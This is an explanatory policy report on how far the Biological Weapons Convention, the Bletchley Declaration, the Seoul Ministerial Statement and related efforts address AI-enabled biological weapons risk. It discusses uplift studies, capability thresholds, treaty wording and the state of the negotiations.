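# Do AI safety agreements and standards address biological risk?

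## How AI bears on biological weapons, and how to read an agreement

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone develops or uses to cause harm, together with the means of delivering it. Most states have renounced such weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become good at biology. They can help a scientist design a protein, plan an experiment or work out why the last one failed, and some of that help would also be useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

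Since 2023, governments, companies and standards bodies have produced many documents on AI safety, including summit declarations, codes, laws and technical standards. Some of them mention biological weapons, occasionally as one word in a list. Whether a mention obliges anyone to act depends on the kind of document, who signed it and, to a surprising degree, the verbs it uses. Judging that requires a rough understanding of what AI might change about biological weapons.

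### Two kinds of AI system

The most familiar AI models are general-purpose ones, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge amounts of text, including scientific papers, and people ask them in plain language to explain something, make a plan or work out what went wrong. When such a model is connected to other software, it becomes an agent, which breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, sometimes by running laboratory equipment.

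Biological design tools learn from biological data instead, such as protein structures and DNA sequences. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the shape a protein will fold into, while others propose new sequences intended to have a property the user specifies. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, coined the term "biological design tools" and drew a still useful distinction: language models mainly let more people do what a few experts already could, while design tools mainly let experts do something worse than before. He called the risks largely speculative at the time. He also recognized that the distinction might not last, since a tool whose proposals worked the first time, without laboratory testing, would also make misuse easier for non-experts.

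AI can do more now than it could then, though less than some headlines suggest. Researchers have used design tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study that takes a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. They treat predicting a structure, designing a working protein, generating a genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as separate achievements, and even an entirely new sequence can be harmless.

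The two kinds of system are also converging, because developers now put chat interfaces on design tools and agents can operate them. The difference still matters for drafting rules, because a rule about the largest general-purpose models covers a handful of companies, while design tools come from universities and firms in many countries. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey looked closely at 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Open release is hard to reverse. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American think tank RAND, explains in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that developers who publish a model for anyone to download can no longer enforce its safety controls.

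Drafters also cannot simply forbid the dangerous capability, because biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve peaceful and harmful purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity, which helped people working on vaccines and treatments. Someone trying to cause harm would want the same kind of prediction. A ban on the capability would also stop the vaccine work, so rules in this area tend to cover other things, such as who gets access, what testing comes first, or what a person may do with the result.

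### From intent to a usable weapon

Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on the pathway to a biological attack. That pathway broadly runs through planning, acquisition, production and delivery, and AI bears on each stage differently.

Planning means deciding what to attempt and learning what it would take. General-purpose models can help most at this stage, because the work is largely reading and organising information. Much of that information is already online, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review commissioned by governments, models let novices find what is relevant and see how it fits together faster than by searching alone. There may also be a psychological effect. Sandbrink pointed out that if an AI assistant makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more people might try it, which would raise the chance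 that one of them succeeds.

Acquisition means getting hold of material and equipment. A model can't supply these, but it might help someone evade the controls that suppliers and governments have set up. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra lists this as a separate category of risk, alongside lowering the barriers to a weapon and designing something that nature has never produced. The most important of these controls for AI is at the companies that make DNA to order, because they turn digital sequences into physical molecules.

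Experts disagree most about production, which is laboratory work. Much of what a good experimenter knows is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and has not been properly written down. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a textbook alone will not teach anyone why a delicate experiment failed or how to fix the next one. The same article quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, who cautions that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Sandbrink distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge. A chatbot probably can't teach the muscle memory of handling a pipette, but it might supply small adjustments that an experienced colleague could put into words, or knowledge scattered across several specialities.

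The main laboratory trial so far seemed reassuring. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically significant advantage in completing a full set of demanding tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. So part of what looked like a lack of hand skills was the effect of bad advice, a problem developers can fix. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a security strategy at all. That warning seems prudent, although the transcripts can't show whether the beginners would have completed the tasks with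 better advice.

Delivery, the last stage, means getting the agent to its victims in a state that can still harm them. There is little public evidence about AI's role in delivery. The human studies that Chan and colleagues review cover written plans, computer analysis and laboratory tasks, and Guerra says that testing the risk from end to end is "really hard".

How much AI helps someone pursue a biological weapon depends on who they are. A lone individual gains information and troubleshooting help but still lacks materials, equipment and practice. An organised group can pool its members' skills and do more with the same information. A state programme already has experts, so it gains relatively little, although a small gain might count for more in absolute terms when added to specialist staff and good laboratories. Announcing a biosecurity strategy in August, RAND (2026) concluded that cutting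 off materials and information may stop the lone individual, while a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or to the odds of getting caught.

These risks are still hypothetical. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself. The worry is that AI makes it easier for people who already intend to build such weapons. It seems to help them get the knowledge they need more than the materials, so governments have two separate things to regulate, the models and the physical supplies, and an agreement that covers only one doesn't regulate the other.

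### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the other means available. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) uses internet-only resources as the comparison, which is the usual choice. The comparison matters because a model that seems alarming when people have no other help can seem unremarkable once they have a search engine.

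In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with no laboratory experience try to grow a harmless yeast culture. Half have internet search, and 20 of them succeed. The other half have search and an AI model, and 35 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a 75% relative improvement. Readers need to know which figure is being reported, because a rise from 1 success to 2 in a group of 100 is a 100% improvement but only one percentage point. If the trial were repeated with 200 trained microbiologists, 95 might succeed with search alone and 96 with search and the model. Uplift depends on the task and the people as well as the model, so a phrase like "the uplift of this model" is incomplete.

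(The yeast is closer to real practice than it looks. Researchers often use harmless stand-ins because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a study of the real thing could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention itself.)

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which extra safeguards become due. Suppose the company behind the model has promised to add safeguards before release if uplift on the yeast test reaches 10 points. The measured uplift was 15 points, but with only 100 people in each group, chance could account for much of the difference between the groups. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points to about 27, which includes the threshold, so the company cannot show whether its model has crossed it.

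In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, although their tests had found no definitive evidence of it. A threshold is therefore only as good as its rule for doubtful cases. If an agreement or standard sets a threshold without such a rule, whoever reads the test results must make the hardest decision.

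### What binds, and what happens when someone ignores it

A treaty is an agreement under international law that binds the states that join it. A company in one of those states usually has to follow the treaty's terms only if the national legislature writes them into law. A state that breaks a treaty breaks international law, but there is no world police force to enforce it. Other states can protest, impose sanctions or withdraw their own cooperation, and they can take the case to an international court if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. Some treaties provide for inspectors, while others rely on members to monitor each other.

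Laws apply directly to companies. If a firm breaks one, a regulator can demand its documents, fine it or order a product off the market, and a court can enforce those measures. A law is limited to the territory of the country that passed it, although it can also cover foreign firms that sell there.

A political declaration is a statement that governments issue together, typically at the end of a summit. It is non-binding, so a government that ignores it breaks no law, but faces embarrassment and perhaps loses some trust. Officials still use declarations to set up institutions and schedule the next meeting, and the people who draft later laws borrow terms from them.

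Codes of practice are more detailed and usually concern companies, which choose whether to sign. On its own, a code has little more force than a declaration. But some codes are tied to a law, and following them is one accepted way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. If a signatory ignores such a code, the regulator may ask how else it plans to comply.

Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and set out how to do something, for example manage a risk, run a test or keep a record. "Shall" normally marks a legal duty in a treaty, but in an ISO standard it marks a requirement only for organisations that claim to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes the standard compulsory. A company that makes the claim and falls short may lose its certificate or a customer.

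Whether an agreement is legally binding and how precise it is are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A treaty can bind its members only to cooperate "where appropriate", while a voluntary standard can specify a procedure down to the form that somebody has to sign. Readers therefore learn very little from the fact that a text is binding until they know what it requires.

### Five questions for any text

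1. Does biology appear, and as a field of science or as a weapon? A paragraph about AI curing disease mentions biology and has no bearing on weapons. Many texts use the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which does cover biological weapons but gives them a quarter of an acronym.
2. Who is supposed to act? It may be states, the companies that build models, the businesses that use them, or nobody in particular.
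3. Which verb carries the commitment? "Recognise" records a belief and "plan" an intention. "Shall" and "must" normally require something.
4. Is there a test, a threshold or a deadline? Without at least one of these, it is hard to tell whether anyone has failed.
5. Who checks, and what follows a breach?

Take an invented sentence of the kind that summits produce:

> Participants recognise that advanced AI may lower barriers to the development of biological weapons, and plan to share approaches to testing the most capable models before the next summit.

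The sentence mentions biology as a weapon, which many texts do not. It covers only governments, so the companies that build the models have no obligations under it. The deadline applies only to sharing approaches, and a government could meet it with a slide presentation, without any model being tested. "The most capable models" is undefined, and on an ordinary reading it excludes a small design tool from a university laboratory. The sentence provides for no compliance checks and no consequences for falling short. Its verbs are "recognise" and "plan", which create no duty for a treaty to make binding, so moving it word for word into a treaty would change very little.

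Now suppose a legislature passes this instead:

> Every developer shall test each new model for biological uplift before release and report the result to the regulator, which may fine a developer that does not.

This one specifies who must act, what they must do, the deadline for testing, and the penalty, but it sets no threshold of uplift above which a model can't be released. A developer could find enormous uplift, report it accurately, release the model the next day, and still be in full compliance.

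## The Biological Weapons Convention and AI

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, does not mention AI. It still bans biological weapons designed with AI, because the ban depends on the purpose of a biological agent, regardless of how it was made. The convention applies much less to the AI model or the company that built it. Since 2023, the convention's members have been negotiating how to strengthen it. Members bring up AI in their speeches, but the draft agreement of October 2025 does not mention it.

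### What the members promise

Under Article I, each member agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of kinds and in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons, equipment, and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. The treaty does not list banned agents. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, but a government that keeps the same virus for use in war violates the treaty.

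Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the convention's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that it keeps the prohibitions relevant to future scientific developments, including pathogens not yet discovered.

Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would include one that a government invented with an AI biological design tool and manufactured for a weapon. At their review conferences, held roughly every five years, members have also reaffirmed that the article applies to all relevant scientific developments.

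The point at which a breach begins is harder to identify. Article I bans development as well as production, so a government can violate it long before it has a finished weapon. But the convention does not expressly ban research, and a sequence on a hard drive is not yet an agent or a toxin. A government that commissioned such a sequence for a weapons programme would struggle to argue that this was not development, while a university that generated the same sequence to test a detection method would have a peaceful justification.

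Article I of the convention does not cover an ordinary AI model, because the model is not an agent or a toxin and was not designed to deliver one. A treaty also binds only states, so the company that built the model cannot breach the convention.

Article III bars members from transferring the forbidden items to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. A government that lent its AI specialists to another country's weapons programme would be in breach. The article applies poorly to a company that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company isn't a state and isn't handing over an agent or a weapon. The wording on assistance also leaves out terrorist groups, although the ban on transfers covers every recipient.

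The convention reaches private companies and individuals through Article IV, which requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities in its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Members usually do this with a criminal law against making biological weapons, which applies whether someone gets help from a chatbot or a textbook. Each member decides whether prevention also requires AI developers to test their models, so a country with strict rules for developers and a country with none may both believe that they comply. AI summits have referred to the convention, as ministers did in Seoul in 2024, but these references don't add to what Article IV requires.

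Article X, by contrast, commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that past review conferences told members not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, but also called for effective export controls. A government could cite the call for export controls to justify limiting foreign access to a biological design tool, and the countries it shut out could object by citing the instruction not to restrict peaceful transfers.

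### A ban without inspectors

No organisation checks whether members keep these promises. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Members of the convention are also supposed to file annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as their high-security laboratories. Some find this difficult, and the draft report suggests letting them file in instalments. The convention's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time posts.

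This weakness allowed the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the convention, to run a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. In the 1990s, members negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the text. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread in the way many people had feared. He may be right, although without inspections it is hard to tell a country that has no programme from one that is hiding a programme.

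Security Council Resolution 1540 covers some of what the convention leaves out. The Council adopted it in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every UN member, including the few that never joined the convention. States must not support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw such attempts, enforce those laws, and control related materials.

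The resolution doesn't mention AI either. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on its own control list. A government would therefore generally have to list a biological design tool for the definition to cover it. A Security Council committee collects reports on what states have done and helps them find assistance, but it has no power to inspect laboratories or AI companies.

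### Four years of negotiation

At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for a member that has come under attack
- organisation and finance

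The convention's member states gave the working group 60 days of meetings over four years and asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. All decisions need consensus, so a single delegation can block any of them.

The group missed the date and ended 2025 without an agreed report. In December, delegates read through the draft line by line, and CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) describes an evening session that ended early because of tiredness and computer trouble. The delegates agreed to meet again in February 2026, using a week taken from the session planned for August.

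The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, marks draft text green if delegates have accepted it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have accepted it only in informal talks. In February, green and yellow text together rose from about 60% of the draft to 75%. By the end of the August session, it had reached 93.5%.

That percentage makes the deal look closer than it is. States accept each paragraph only provisionally, and if the whole report fails, none of them has to stand by any part of it. The remaining text also contains some of the oldest disputes, including whether the annual meeting of members may take decisions between review conferences and what to do about countries that refuse export licences. Delegations can hold up even yellow text. On 18 August, Russia repeatedly refused to turn passages green until other delegations accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the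 document, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*.

Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States has also been an obstacle. He reports that it alone refused language on geographical representation and gender balance and resisted money from donors outside the membership.

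On 31 August, Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of members follows on 14–16 December. Some delegates have begun to openly ask whether another forum would work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious candidate.

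### What the draft asks of states

In his opening remarks at the August session, Ambassador Meyer cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unlike any found in nature. CBW Events quotes his conclusion that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", along with opportunities for medicine. He worried that these abilities were advancing faster than governments' understanding of how to govern them, and told delegates that closing that gap was the reason for their work.

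The October 2025 draft is less direct, referring throughout to "emerging and converging technologies", which include AI but also gene editing, automation and future technologies. Members "are encouraged" to monitor these technologies and "invited" to share how they handle them at home. They may also make "voluntary use" of methods for spotting dangers early. Negotiators have revised the text many times since, most recently in a version circulated on 27 August 2026. The passages on scientific advice that the chair read out on 18 August still referred to scientific and technological developments in general.

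One paragraph in the October draft uses stronger language, echoing Article IV, about national measures to "prohibit and prevent the possible intentional misuse of biology" that arises from new technologies. But the recommendation is only that members "should" take their national circumstances and relevant international agreements into account while they develop such measures. A government could claim to have followed it after carefully considering its circumstances and concluding that it needed no rule for AI developers.

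The draft's wording is as broad as Article I's, but it only encourages members to act, whereas Article I imposes a ban. It sets no test or deadline, and nobody would check what members do. Leaving AI unnamed does have advantages. Article I has lasted because its drafters described a purpose instead of listing technologies, and a paragraph about today's models might look dated by the next review conference. Naming AI would also give delegations another word to argue over. In August, they could not agree whether to "acknowledge" or merely "take note" of a set of voluntary guidelines for scientists.

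Some specialists want members to go further. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, published recommendations from panellists that mention AI explicitly. Geoffrey Otim proposed a safety framework, aligned with the convention, for AI tools used in biological design. It would harmonise safety filters and audit expectations, set tiers of access by risk, and define which designs are off limits. It would also include guidelines on developers' responsibilities and help countries in the Global South use the safeguarded tools. Sana Zakaria made the more modest request that the convention's planned scientific advisers share their findings on such tools promptly and openly.

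Only Otim's proposal would affect developers, so it would probably be harder to get through a body that works by consensus. Zakaria's just requires members to agree to create the advisers.

### A scientific advisory mechanism

The convention has no standing body of scientific advisers. Article XII requires members to take new science into account when they review the treaty, but does not specify who should explain the science. The draft would create an advisory mechanism with two permanent parts. Each member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would first assess the assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics and produce findings and recommendations.

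Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could examine a narrow question in depth, with specialists from outside the two bodies. A detailed study of AI would most likely take place in one of these groups, because biologists nominated by governments may know little about how developers train or test a model. Under the October draft, group members would have to be citizens of states in the convention, but the chair could also invite experts from industry and universities to contribute. The mechanism would advise states in the convention but could not make decisions for them. Its meetings would be closed, and its experts would write their reports by consensus and include any minority views.

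Much of the argument in August was about how often members would receive reports. Russia wanted the Reporting Committee's reports to go to the review conference, which meets only about once in five years. The British delegate objected that advice on emerging science loses much of its value if five annual reports are delivered together. AI is a good example, since the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models began to look dated within about a year. Delegates eventually agreed that the Review Group would report to members annually, with a five-year compilation for the review conference.

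The mechanism does not exist yet, and the earliest likely opportunity to create it is the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Ambassador Meyer warned that if that conference only starts a further process, some decisions may have to wait until the Eleventh, in 2032.

The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a worldwide network of science academies, ran a trial of an advisory body for the convention at a meeting in Trieste about AI. It prepared with an online meeting in November 2023 on what AI might mean for biosecurity and for cooperation under the convention, and it also produced a technical report. The trial is useful evidence that experts can work on AI in this format, but the academies did not need Russia, Iran and the United States to approve the arrangements first.

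The Chemical Weapons Convention's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, already has a Scientific Advisory Board. The board's temporary working group on AI published its report as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the time, the biological weapons negotiators were still discussing how to appoint a committee.

### AI as a way of checking compliance

AI might help a person or a government break the convention, but it might also help members catch violations. Software could compare a country's annual reports with its scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, and flag discrepancies. An agreement could cover this use of AI without addressing the risk from AI models, or vice versa.

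The United States has given the idea the most publicity. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it detected a possible violation.

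Little seems to have come of it in Geneva. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions describe several American interventions on verification, none of which concerns an AI system. In February, the United States proposed that future work on verification concentrate on Articles I and II, the second of which requires members to destroy any weapons they already have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the duty to share technology under Article X. In August, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The United States may be developing an AI system outside these negotiations.

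The draft would set up another working group, on compliance and verification. Its tasks would include studying scientific developments that might make new checks possible. The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, so on the current calendar members would not consider its conclusions until 2032 unless they called a special conference.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) examines how AI, together with distributed ledgers, could strengthen the main functions of the Biological Weapons Convention. Distributed ledgers are shared records that no single participant can secretly alter. SIPRI also discusses problems common to the possible uses, including data integrity, human oversight, balancing transparency with security, and unequal access to the technology.

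The convention's own reporting system shows the difficulty with data. If many countries file late or not at all, a missing report is weak evidence that a country is hiding something. Balancing transparency and security is harder. Members will want to know how an AI system reaches its conclusions before they trust it, especially if a rival built it, but a full explanation would also help a violator avoid detection. Countries without their own AI specialists would have to trust someone else's assessment of the result.

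Human oversight matters because violations are presumably rare. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 laboratories, 10 of which are secretly working on weapons, and it flags 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the others. That produces about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the flagged laboratories have done anything wrong. A better system would produce fewer false alarms, but the general purpose criterion limits how much it can improve. The same equipment and the same virus may be legal or illegal depending on their intended use, and trade records rarely show intent.

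People would therefore have to investigate the 509 laboratories on the list by asking questions, examining documents and, in some cases, visiting. The convention does not currently require any member to let them in.

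## The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement

The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological weapons but mostly leaves out AI models. Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits that treat biological weapons as one of several risks from AI. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "biotechnology" once and never mentions biological weapons. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, ministers explicitly named biological weapons and planned to develop shared thresholds for dangerous AI. Neither text is binding, and more than a year later it was still unclear what the thresholds should be.

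The Seoul summit's passage on biological weapons is in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to on 22 May. The Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the day before, doesn't mention biology. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

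On the five questions set out earlier, the Bletchley and ministerial texts compare as follows:

| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does biology appear, and as a weapon? | "Biotechnology" appears once, as an area of concern | Yes, as a weapon |
| Who is supposed to act? | Mainly governments, with some encouragement for companies | Mainly governments, working with companies and researchers |
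| Which verbs carry the commitments? | "Affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | "Recognize", "affirm", "plan" |
| Is there a test, threshold or deadline? | No | No test or threshold, but a target date for proposals |
| Who checks, and what follows a breach? | Nobody, and nothing | Nobody, and nothing |

### One word at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, mentions biotechnology in a paragraph about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The governments recognised that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or from problems in controlling a model, and said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

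Misuse in biotechnology presumably includes making a weapon, but the phrase would apply equally to faked clinical-trial data or an accident in an automated laboratory. The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "weapon", "pathogen" or "toxin", or mention the Biological Weapons Convention.

On the day governments agreed the declaration, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired a summit roundtable on misuse. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable concluded, among other things, that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. The UK published the conclusions as host, after reviewing them with the roundtable chairs. The declaration needed the approval of 28 countries and the EU, which may be why its wording is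 much milder.

Most of the Bletchley Declaration concerns general-purpose models, but its description of frontier AI also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. A biological design tool is narrow AI, so the phrase could cover tools that a rule about large language models would miss.

Whether the Bletchley Declaration covers protein design tools depends on how one reads its requirement that capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of the time. A protein design tool may be far better than GPT-4 at designing proteins, but it can't do other things GPT-4 can, such as write an email. The declaration therefore covers the tool if capabilities are compared task by task, but not if they are compared overall. It also doesn't specify which narrow systems are "relevant".

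The declaration asks little of the companies that build these systems. Governments affirmed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, but didn't ask them to submit models for testing. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, generously describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

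According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some countries and companies went further in a separate agreement on 2 November, which committed them to government-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Participants left some harder ideas for later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume a model is dangerous once it reaches a certain capability threshold, and to keep it off the market until someone proves it safe.

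### What ministers added in Seoul

The Seoul statement addresses biological weapons in paragraph 1.3. Ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The paragraph does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

Ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualification matters for Israel, which endorsed both summit texts but has neither signed nor joined the biological convention, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*. Endorsing the Seoul statement did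 not give Israel any obligations under that treaty, though Resolution 1540 already applied to it, as to every UN member.

The treaty references add nothing legally. The new content of paragraph 1.3 is its description of a dangerous capability, but ministers did not define the key words in that description.

"Meaningfully" implies a minimum amount of help without specifying it. The Bletchley roundtable thought that GPT-4 made attacks slightly easier, and two ministers could read the text correctly and still disagree about whether that is meaningful. The text also sets no baseline, so the help could be measured against internet search or against no help at all.

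Whether assistance is meaningful also depends on who receives it. In the hypothetical yeast trial described earlier, the AI model helped beginners far more than it helped trained microbiologists. A government would probably judge that assistance meaningful if it tested the model on beginners, but probably not if it tested the model on microbiologists. The drafters would have had only thin evidence for any number they picked in May 2024, since the main laboratory trial used models that came out a year later.

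The term "non-state actors" excludes governments. Resolution 1540 defines them as individuals and organisations acting without the lawful authority of any state, which includes both a lone amateur and a well-funded group with its own scientists. Ministers did not indicate which they meant, and AI probably helps the two by different amounts. A group that a government secretly pays is also hard to classify, because outsiders may not be able to tell whose authority it acts under.

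The focus on non-state actors continued from Bletchley, where the misuse discussions were primarily about such actors, according to Michael Frank in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. This focus is understandable, because ministers would have struggled to agree if they had to accuse one another's governments of planning biological attacks. But under paragraph 1.3, a model that was useless to amateurs and valuable to a state weapons programme would not count as a severe risk. Biological design tools might well be such models, since they mainly help experts. The Biological Weapons Convention does forbid the state programme itself.

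Ministers wrote that severe risks "could" come from a "potential" capability, and that assessing a model "may involve" measuring that capability. This wording leaves open whether any existing model is dangerous, so ministers who disagreed about that could all endorse it. It also gives no guidance on what to do when tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in 2025.

The Seoul statement is less clear than the Bletchley Declaration about which AI it covers. Ministers referred mostly to "frontier AI models or systems" without defining them, and dropped the words about narrow AI. A reader could apply the Bletchley description, since most of the same governments had endorsed it six months earlier, but the developer of a biological design tool could also reasonably conclude that paragraph 1.3 does not apply to them.

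In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks from frontier AI, but only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff, even if it is the company's most capable model.

### The plan for shared thresholds

The statement's most concrete promise is in paragraph W3. Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

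If everything had gone to plan, governments would have arrived in Paris with proposals to consider, but they had not promised to adopt them. The publicity claimed more than this. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and quoted the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines", although the article acknowledged that the statement "lacked specificity".

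Much of the visible follow-up took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In 2024 it surveyed experts and invited comments from the public. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked basic questions, such as how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeded one. A meeting summary from the OECD (2025) records that researchers presented preliminary results of the survey and consultation to one of its expert groups, and linked the work to the Seoul summit.

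On 7 February 2025, just before the main meetings in Paris, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds as an official side event. The announcement, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition ministers had agreed in Seoul. The first panel was on "Why (or why not) thresholds?", which suggests the participants were far from choosing a number. A later summary, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including how to measure whether a system has reached a threshold and what should happen if it has.

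The governments in Paris did not take up the matter. Their statement, in the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, only notes the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The regulatory news service MLex reported that an early draft had included a promise to monitor progress on those commitments.

Six months later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) published the full results of the OECD survey in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They wrote that it was still unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. Most agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system had crossed a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that companies should disclose a breach. They did not agree on what else a company should do after a breach, or on how to justify any particular threshold. Support for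 thresholds may also be weaker than it looks, because the survey never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants volunteered doubts.

Besides the disagreement among experts, another difficulty was that Paragraph W3 combines two kinds of threshold that are hard to connect. A risk threshold is based on how likely and how severe a harm would be, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Testers can measure a capability, but governments care about the harm, and estimating the harm from the capability takes a lot of guesswork.

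Suppose governments agreed to call the risk severe if they expected more than one successful biological attack per century. If 40 groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected rate is one successful attack every 250 years, which is below the threshold. A new AI model that triples each group's chance would raise the rate to about one every 83 years, which is above it. But if only 10 groups try each year, the same model would bring the rate to about one every 333 years, which is still below it. Whether the model makes the risk severe therefore depends on how many groups are trying, which nobody knows.

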